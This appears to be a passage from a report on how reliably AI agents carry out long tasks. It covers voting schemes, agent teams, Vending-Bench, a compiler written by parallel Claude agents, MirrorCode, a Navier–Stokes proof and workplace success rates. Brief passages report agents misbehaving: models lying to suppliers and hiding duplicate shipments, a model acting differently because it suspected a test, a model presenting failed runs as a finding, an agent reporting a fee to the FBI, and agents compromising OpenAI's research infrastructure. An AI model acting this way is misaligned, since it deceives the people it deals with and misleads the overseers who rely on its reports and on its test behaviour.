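The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is close to k if errors are rare. The lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s × ln(s). For example, with a 1% error rate, a task 1,000 times as long needs about 1,500 times as many votes. This is far better than the exponential decay in success rate in the simple model of errors.

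Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost for several models and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it was cheap and accurate enough. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting works only if the votes don't share the same mistakes. In two test runs on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini got no position wrong both times. But in the full run, some positions had much higher error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discards any answer that has the wrong format or is longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, probably because the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. Discarding the long and misformatted answers hardly changed the average error rate but reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

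If the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one at some step, more votes make the wrong result more likely. A million-step task therefore needs the right move to be the model's most likely choice at every step, which is a much stronger condition than high average accuracy.

The steps also have to be small, because if each call made several moves, votes would count together only when the whole sequences matched. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost model, with a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 100 moves about doubles the cost, and giving it 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000 because two calls would hardly ever return the same correct sequence.

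Most work doesn't consist of such steps. In the billing example, the agent didn't know in advance that it would have to revise the refund code, and two agents could write different fixes that both work. MAKER's designers chose the strategy and divided the task into steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can make the very long plans they can carry out. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle, which a short program can solve, to test how reliably models carry out steps. They have begun to extend the method to multiplying large numbers, where agents also vote on how to divide the problem, and describe the first results as promising.

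### Splitting a budget between attempts

The simplest way to use several agents is to let them work separately and accept any correct result. AISI compared one long attempt with ten attempts that split the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
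| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

(For HealthBench, success here means an answer that scored above the median.)

Splitting the token budget across several short attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where models answer from their own knowledge, without tools. On the other three it helped only near the largest budgets, because each short attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. The benefit was generally smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer problems in ten short attempts than in one long one, though 12 problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

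### When teams help

Agents in a real team also divide the work or exchange messages. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents that had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Their experiment now covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, up from 180 in their first results, and uses six benchmarks. The nine models range up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

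The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and their outputs are combined into one answer without being compared. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate one another. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also exchange some messages with each other.

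| Task | Single agent's success | Best team's relative change | Worst team's relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all benchmarks and team structures, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Kim and colleagues explain these differences with records of individual runs. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at a company's operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these things one after another and ran out of room to do them all thoroughly.

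In the Minecraft task, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent. The team used much of its budget on messages, though the job needed hardly any.

### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones. These factors measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, estimated from the tokens in the run records. They don't measure the increase in wrong answers.

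The number of failed tasks changed much less. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The lower error factor for centralised teams suggests that a lead agent that reviews results catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. But the error factor didn't predict performance once the statistical model included the team's other features.

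### The 45% threshold

The statistical model also suggests that teams stop helping when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. In that model, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × b

where b is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, there are fewer failures left for a team to fix, while the cost of coordination remains.

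The exact figure is much less certain than it looks, since the 95% interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Some results in the table also don't fit the rule. The best team on office tasks did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time, and the centralised team did 19% worse on command-line tasks even though single agents were well below the threshold there.

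*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of the combinations tested, but these covered only software bugs and command-line tasks, with just 20 tasks from each benchmark. The full statistical model picked the best setup, whether a team structure or a single agent, in 87% of held-out cases. It predicted success rates less well, accounting for 37% of their variation, compared with about half in the smaller version of the study.

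As models improve, single agents will pass the 45% success threshold on more of today's tasks, and teams will become less useful for those. People may then give agents harder tasks, on which a single agent again falls below the threshold. Under this rule, teams could still help with those tasks, but only if the work can be divided.

Other experiments found that adding agents can lower performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one alone. According to NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, average accuracy peaked with 16 agents and fell in larger groups, as the agents produced more competing interpretations of the same information.

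Better models aren't necessarily better team members. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on tasks where they lost nothing by helping others and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by doing so. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of those that had lacked the skill to coordinate. At least some of the losses in teams therefore come from how the teams are designed, and better rules could reduce them.

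### The argument about swarms

These teams are tiny compared with the swarms of thousands of agents that AI companies now run. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents mainly add speed. A swarm can solve many problems at once, but its advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly as the swarm grows and may disappear. Naam disputes the idea that millions of copies of a model could do AI research so well that each advance speeds up the next. He says such forecasts assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found.

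A swarm of agents can do more than finish easy work faster. The best example is from September 2026, when OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But a single success doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because one agent or a small team with the same model and total compute might also have solved it.

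A simple calculation suggests how both sides could be right. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, and agents succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1% with 100 agents and 63% with 10,000. One success is enough if a computer can check the answer. But if each agent's chance is ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many agents to do as well, and if each agent has no chance, adding more doesn't help.

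Agents that share partial results could do better than this, because one agent's discovery can help all the others. They could also do worse if they copy one another's mistakes. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and that his conclusion could change if agents get better at dividing problems. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the gains will differ greatly between problems.

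## Case reports of very long runs

Controlled experiments seldom let agents work for more than a few hours, so the evidence on longer runs comes mostly from individual cases. Four have been published in enough detail to show where progress slowed: a simulated vending-machine business, a compiler, a set of rebuilt programs and a mathematical proof. The business and the rebuilt programs are benchmarks with a fixed number of runs per model, while the compiler and the proof are single projects that succeeded.

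### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent searched the web for wholesalers, ordered goods by email, and told a sub-agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The agents got no help except an automatic reminder to continue when they stopped using tools.

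Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best over five runs, with an average final net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. A person who played once, for five hours, ended with $844. Every model had runs that went wrong, usually because of the same small mistake. A confirmation email said what day an order would arrive, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had come, and got an error from the sub-agent. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents treated it as a crisis. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which did nothing, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered, though Gemini 2.0 Flash did after hundreds of useless messages,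 when it noticed the date on an old email.

Self-conditioning fits the pattern of breakdowns better than a full context does. The context held only the last 30,000 tokens, and if filling it had caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped at about the time it filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after that point on average, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 24 days before it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, which is weak evidence by itself because with nine data points the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. A better reason to doubt that a full context was the cause is that GPT-4o mini also broke down with a 10,000-token memory, and larger memories made its results worse.

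Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. According to an Andon Labs slide from a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks on the slide.

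In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. A run cost $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The best models now use their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year, whereas in 2025 tool use declined before sales stopped. Much of the difference between models now comes from how well they find suppliers and bargain with them. The best score has risen almost linearly, by $822 a month. This is consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, because the sales from one vending machine are limited however well a model manages it.

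A generally stronger model doesn't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, while Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, although it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. The model recalled details of the original Vending-Bench paper, suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps set by the testers, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore have more to do with how it behaves in a test than with how long it can stay on task. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending benchmark, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

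The failures that Andon Labs now describes mostly involve dishonesty rather than confusion. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers and wrote this into its notes as a policy.

Real customers have been harder for AI agents to win than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models start real online businesses. Eight of those listed in December 2026 had made 11 sales in total and had lost between $18 and $503 each, though the test had only just begun.

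### A compiler written by 16 agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's goal was for it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code.

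No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by creating a small file in a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes with everyone else's and then stopped. The scaffold then started a fresh session. Even if all 16 agents ran around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours. The two-week run therefore consisted of many short sessions, connected by the code, the tests and the progress files that Carlini told the agents to maintain. An agent's mistaken reasoning disappeared when its session ended, unless the agent had written it down.

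Carlini put most of his effort into the agents' environment, including the tests, and wrote none of the compiler himself. At first, hundreds of separate tests were failing, so each agent could pick a different one, and the pass rate reached 99%. Progress stopped at the kernel because compiling it is effectively one giant test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

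The way out was GCC, an established compiler that Carlini knew to be reliable. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that remainder. Suppose that 20 files out of 2,000 trigger bugs, and each agent gets a random 100 to compile with Claude's compiler. An agent's kernel then contains one faulty file on average, usually a different one from its neighbour's, and halving the 100 repeatedly finds it in about seven more builds. The agents could work in parallel again, and eventually their compiler handled every file. (Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further technique.)

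Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests for every change and stricter rules for accepting changes, but still concluded that the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities". He tried hard to fix several remaining faults and only partly succeeded. For example, the code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs had to fit into 32 kilobytes, but Claude's version produced over 60, so the finished compiler calls GCC for that step. The compiler's own output also runs slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off.

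The earlier formula for self-correction suggests how such a project can stall. If each round of changes repairs 10% of the broken features and breaks 0.1% of the working ones, the share of features that work settles at 99%. Carlini didn't measure these rates, but the breakage rate probably rises as a program grows, because each change can affect more existing code, and tests lower it only for the features they cover.

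The result was still a real compiler that built several widely used programs and Linux for three kinds of processor. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

### Rebuilding whole programs

In MirrorCode, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation, run the original to compare outputs, and test its own version on a set of visible examples. On average, about a third of the tests are hidden, so the agent can't pass by memorising the visible answers. It solves the task only if its program gives the exact output on every test. A single agent does all the work, and the scaffold summarises its history when the context fills up.

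Rein (2026) announced preliminary results for Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* in April, and the full benchmark of 25 programs followed in the summer. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. METR's 50% horizon for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 12 hours. One program can't contradict an average over many tasks, but the gap is large. Access to the original program helps explain it, because the agent could get the correct output at any time and never had to guess what users wanted.

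Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The requirement to pass every test makes this look slightly worse than it is. The best versions of gotree count as failures because they passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, though Epoch AI treats them as nearly perfect.

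These results required large budgets. Many coding benchmarks limit an attempt to between $1 and $10, which would have stopped the gotree run after at most 4% of its spending. The longest run that Epoch AI mentions lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, without human intervention. It may well have failed, since it was on one of the largest programs. The public leaderboard now limits each attempt to ten billion tokens and seven days, so it would cut off a 19-day run.

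Models have probably seen the source code of many of these programs in training, because it is public. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they did show signs of having memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the successes.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

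The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how a system of agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents used an internal model considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

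On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, OpenAI put agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions. For Navier–Stokes, some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions, a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

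People then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours turning it into a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify.

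The 10,000 agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, and OpenAI denies the allegation.

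A proof checker is about as reliable as an automatic check can be, and it makes thousands of failed attempts harmless. But in this run the complete check came only after the search had ended, so for most of the 88 hours the agents and the people directing them had to judge which unfinished ideas were promising. The agents could run code, so they may have tested parts of the argument along the way. The clearest sign of progress was the solution of the easier problem, which led OpenAI to redirect the whole effort.

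### What kept runs going

The cases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but several stages of the compiler project used the same model and the same kind of notes. The table lists those stages separately.

| Run | Automatic check while working | Notes outside the context | Work split between agents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (2025) | None | Available, often unread | Very little | Every model had breakdowns |
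| Vending-Bench 2, best models | None | Better tools | No | Steady work all year |
| Compiler, separate tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | 99% of tests passed |
| Compiler, kernel before GCC test | Only for the whole kernel | Yes | No | Stuck |
| Compiler, kernel with GCC test | For small groups of files | Yes | Yes | Kernel compiled |
| Compiler, last stage | Incomplete | Yes | Yes | New features broke old ones |
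| MirrorCode, gotree | Yes | Summaries and files | No | All but one test passed |
| MirrorCode, hardest programs | Yes | Summaries and files | No | Failed |
| Navier–Stokes | Partial at most | Ideas shared between groups | Yes | Proof found |

Agents kept notes in both the successful runs and the failed ones. The compiler agents had notes at every stage, including the stages where they got stuck. In 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each simulated day and never looked at it again. Notes are probably necessary when every session starts with an empty context, but they preserve bad decisions, such as Grok 4.7's policy on duplicate shipments, as well as good ones.

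Splitting the work isn't essential either, since one agent rebuilt gotree alone. But it matters for speed, and it is necessary for using more than one agent. This agrees with the controlled studies of teams, where the benefit of adding agents depended on whether the task could be divided.

An automatic check is the best-supported explanation for progress in these runs, and the strongest evidence comes from the kernel. The agents could already see that the kernel didn't work, and progress resumed when Carlini gave them a check that showed roughly where the fault was. That check also let them divide the work, so this case doesn't show whether the more precise feedback or the division of work mattered more. A precise check often makes work divisible, because agents can then fix one part without waiting for the rest.

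A good check doesn't guarantee success, as the hardest MirrorCode programs show. It isn't always necessary either, since the best models now run the simulated business for a year with only their sales and bank balance to go by. The model itself matters at least as much as any of the three factors. Carlini had tried the compiler project with every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus models barely produced a working compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Some of that progress probably came from improvements to the scaffold and tests between attempts.

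### Failed runs that nobody publishes

Carlini's list of failures with earlier models is unusual, because a company that spends two weeks and $20,000 on a project that comes to nothing has little reason to write about it. If 20 teams each try something with a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Readers who see only the successes would see much the same thing if each team's chance were 90%. The compiler and the proof show that such work is possible, but not how often a similar project would succeed.

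The Navier–Stokes effort also involved some selection. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to other problems, including the easier one that the agents solved. OpenAI moved agents away from the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so nobody knows whether those attempts had reached a dead end or just needed more time. Because the successful search ended when it found a proof, it can't show how long the agents would have kept making progress on a harder problem.

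Benchmarks reduce this problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting the failures. But long runs are expensive, so Vending-Bench 2 uses only five or six per model, and the MirrorCode leaderboard uses three per task. If a model completes five one-year simulated runs without a breakdown, its breakdown rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that rate would have five good runs in a row about one time in twenty.

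## Agents at work inside organisations

When a company logs how its staff use agents, it records failures as well as successes on real work, which avoids the selection bias of most case reports. But the figures depend on which tasks staff choose to hand over, when they step in and when they give up.

### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI published records of its research staff in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The table gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

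| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

The length and outcome of each task are estimates. For the September report, an agentic AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped them by roughly how long a person would have taken. Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people doing the same work. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excluded a lot of open-ended research. The November comparison uses an updated method, so its rates may not match September's.

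Success without intervention is a demanding standard. In the September data, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If that were still true in October, an unassisted success rate of 35% would mean that more than 70% of these tasks succeeded with or without intervention. An intervention may rescue a failing agent or only supply a detail the researcher forgot to mention.

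OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate would rise even with the same models. The rate could also understate capability gains, because the September report describes researchers handing over longer and more high-level work. For example, if agents went from 40% to 70% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 30% on messy ones, while messy tasks grew from 20% to 60% of requests, the overall rate would rise from 34% to 46%. With the original mix, it would have reached 62%.

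Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users.

OpenAI's researchers have also been using far more agent time. Until June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday, and in October the daily average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The median researcher's daily use, valued at public prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though part of that increase may come from a shift to more expensive models.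 Some of the improvement in success rates may therefore come from spending more on each task, as in the experiments with token budgets.

None of this measures useful output, but OpenAI has some indirect signs of it. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for helping researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies they believe agents make a team at least 1.7 times as productive. The same staff complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

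### Horizons on real work

OpenAI's two bands allow a rough estimate of a workplace time horizon. The next table gives estimates from a logistic curve and a Weibull curve, each drawn through the two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the bands.

| Curve | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
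| Logistic | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Weibull | 35 minutes | 2.2 hours | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Both curves put the 50% horizon in October at 2.2 hours. The best models METR tested on its own tasks reached about a work week, about 18 times as long.

Naam makes the comparison at 80%, where the gap is wider. He uses each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate its horizon on METR's tasks, then divides that estimate by the horizon he derives from company records. For Google, he uses data from Gemini 4 Argon's model card, the technical description published with the model. The workplace horizons in the first row of the next table follow from his ratios.

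| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Implied 80% horizon at work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark estimate for the same model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Estimate for the best model from any company | 133 times as long | 177 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times as long | 114 times as long |

The 12-minute figure falls within the rough estimate of 10 to 16 minutes above, and two companies with different models had similar results. Naam's explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier work of a real job.

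The ratios in the second row are more credible than those in the third. The third row compares OpenAI's agents with a model that OpenAI's researchers may not have been using, and it relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was estimated rather than measured and looks too high. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curves discussed earlier give an 80% horizon of between 4 hours (logistic) and 13 hours (constant hazard), or 20 to 65 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 33-fold ratio falls within that range.

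Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predict. The evidence for this is weaker, because estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on the choice of curve. In the rough estimates for March to October, it hardly changed with a logistic curve but tripled with a Weibull curve, since both extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The 50% horizon, which is much closer to the data, grew by a factor of 2.6 or 3.8, depending on the curve. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of 3.8 over the same seven months. At the 50% level, horizons at OpenAI may therefore be growing almost as fast as on METR's tasks, although they are much shorter.

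### Why the gap is so large

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert. The conversion can be off for a single model, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, but that estimate was too low, and only by a factor of about two. That error is small next to a 33-fold gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold ratio, which compares models with themselves. Naam says he uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such records, only Anthropic can show whether its agents do much better on its own research.

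The objection that some requests are impossible is stronger. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow or a result that the data don't support. METR's designers try to exclude such tasks, but requests in an office aren't screened in this way. The next table shows the logistic curve refitted to OpenAI's October figures after removing a given share of requests as impossible, assuming that the share is the same in both bands.

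| Impossible requests | 50% horizon on the rest | 80% horizon on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. If 20% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80% overall. Removing them would make the 80% horizon 2.7 times as long and cut the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. A share much larger than 20% seems unlikely, at least for monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time, so at most 21% of requests can have been impossible.

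The messiness of real work probably explains more of the gap. Transformer quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Besides being scored automatically, METR's tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom punish a single mistake. Research at OpenAI has all three complications. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. A success rate per task doesn't measure disruptions like that.

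METR's November update similarly found that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America. In OpenAI's own records for October, the success rate was 79% on monitoring but 25% on inference and serving code. On that month's logistic curve, making a task 39 times longer would have an equally large effect. Length may explain some of the difference, since monitoring jobs could be shorter. Even so, the variation between kinds of work inside one company seems about as large as Naam's whole gap between benchmark and workplace.

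An agent at work has to learn about private code, unwritten conventions and recent failed experiments, while METR puts everything necessary in the task instructions. Context can also change the measured length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a colleague who knows the project well, and a newcomer would take three times as long, then OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes would correspond to 36 minutes on METR's scale, even though the agent's ability is the same.

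Expressing the gap as a ratio of times is also a problem. Naam's workplace horizons of 9 and 12 minutes are both in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where Fithian found that METR's tasks were almost equally hard for AI. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, slightly better agents could have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, which would reduce the ratio from 33 to 13.

Impossible requests and differences in how people estimate time could together explain much of the 33-fold gap, but these adjustments overlap, so their effects can't be multiplied together. The rest most likely comes from messier tasks and missing context. Stricter standards could also contribute, though there is little sign of them in OpenAI's records, where an AI classifier judges success. Such standards matter more when an employer reviews the finished work.

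### Would an employer accept the work?

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI reports that the first round used six models and 11 tasks. Reviewers graded the work using a rubric, or checklist, for each task, and held it to the same standards as a human colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

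The work still failed, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of it from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A test that checks only whether the program works would miss this kind of error, because the agent runs the code correctly and finishes the job. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style and had plenty of examples to follow, but it produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

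A new round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

A model can do 65% of the work and complete none of the tasks partly because completing a task means meeting every item in its rubric. If a task had ten items and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. As rubric scores rise, the amount of acceptable work could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then increase quickly. Real rubric items aren't independent, and some are much harder than others. Hong and colleagues suspect that models collect most of their points on easier items,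 such as suggesting promising research directions, and lose them on harder ones, such as turning a direction into an experiment somebody could run.

Epoch AI also removed a basic charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. This is good evidence that agents are taking over some real tasks, but removing the task makes the headline result less informative. If the testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the test however much they improve.

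The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* gives its results from the time of GPT-5, when the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. Those scores are too old to be good evidence about current agents, but the reasons for failure are more useful. About 46% of the failed projects were complete but below professional quality, and 36% were incomplete or in an unusable form. An agent that can work for longer might finish many of the incomplete projects, but longer runs alone wouldn't make it better at judging what a client will accept.

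### Work that Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, which is a looser measure than unassisted success. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with tasks weighted by the time a person would need. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, fixed it, tested the fix and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

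The definition exaggerates the growth of more than 26-fold in six months, which seems far faster than anything in OpenAI's records. A task counts only once Claude does most of it. If Claude's share of a typical task grew from 45% to 55%, many tasks could start to count at about the same time, even though people were doing only slightly less of the work. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind the index, so errors in its judgment of its own contribution could affect the trend. And because the measure includes supervised work, a rate of 26% doesn't mean that Claude could do a quarter of Anthropic's research unsupervised.

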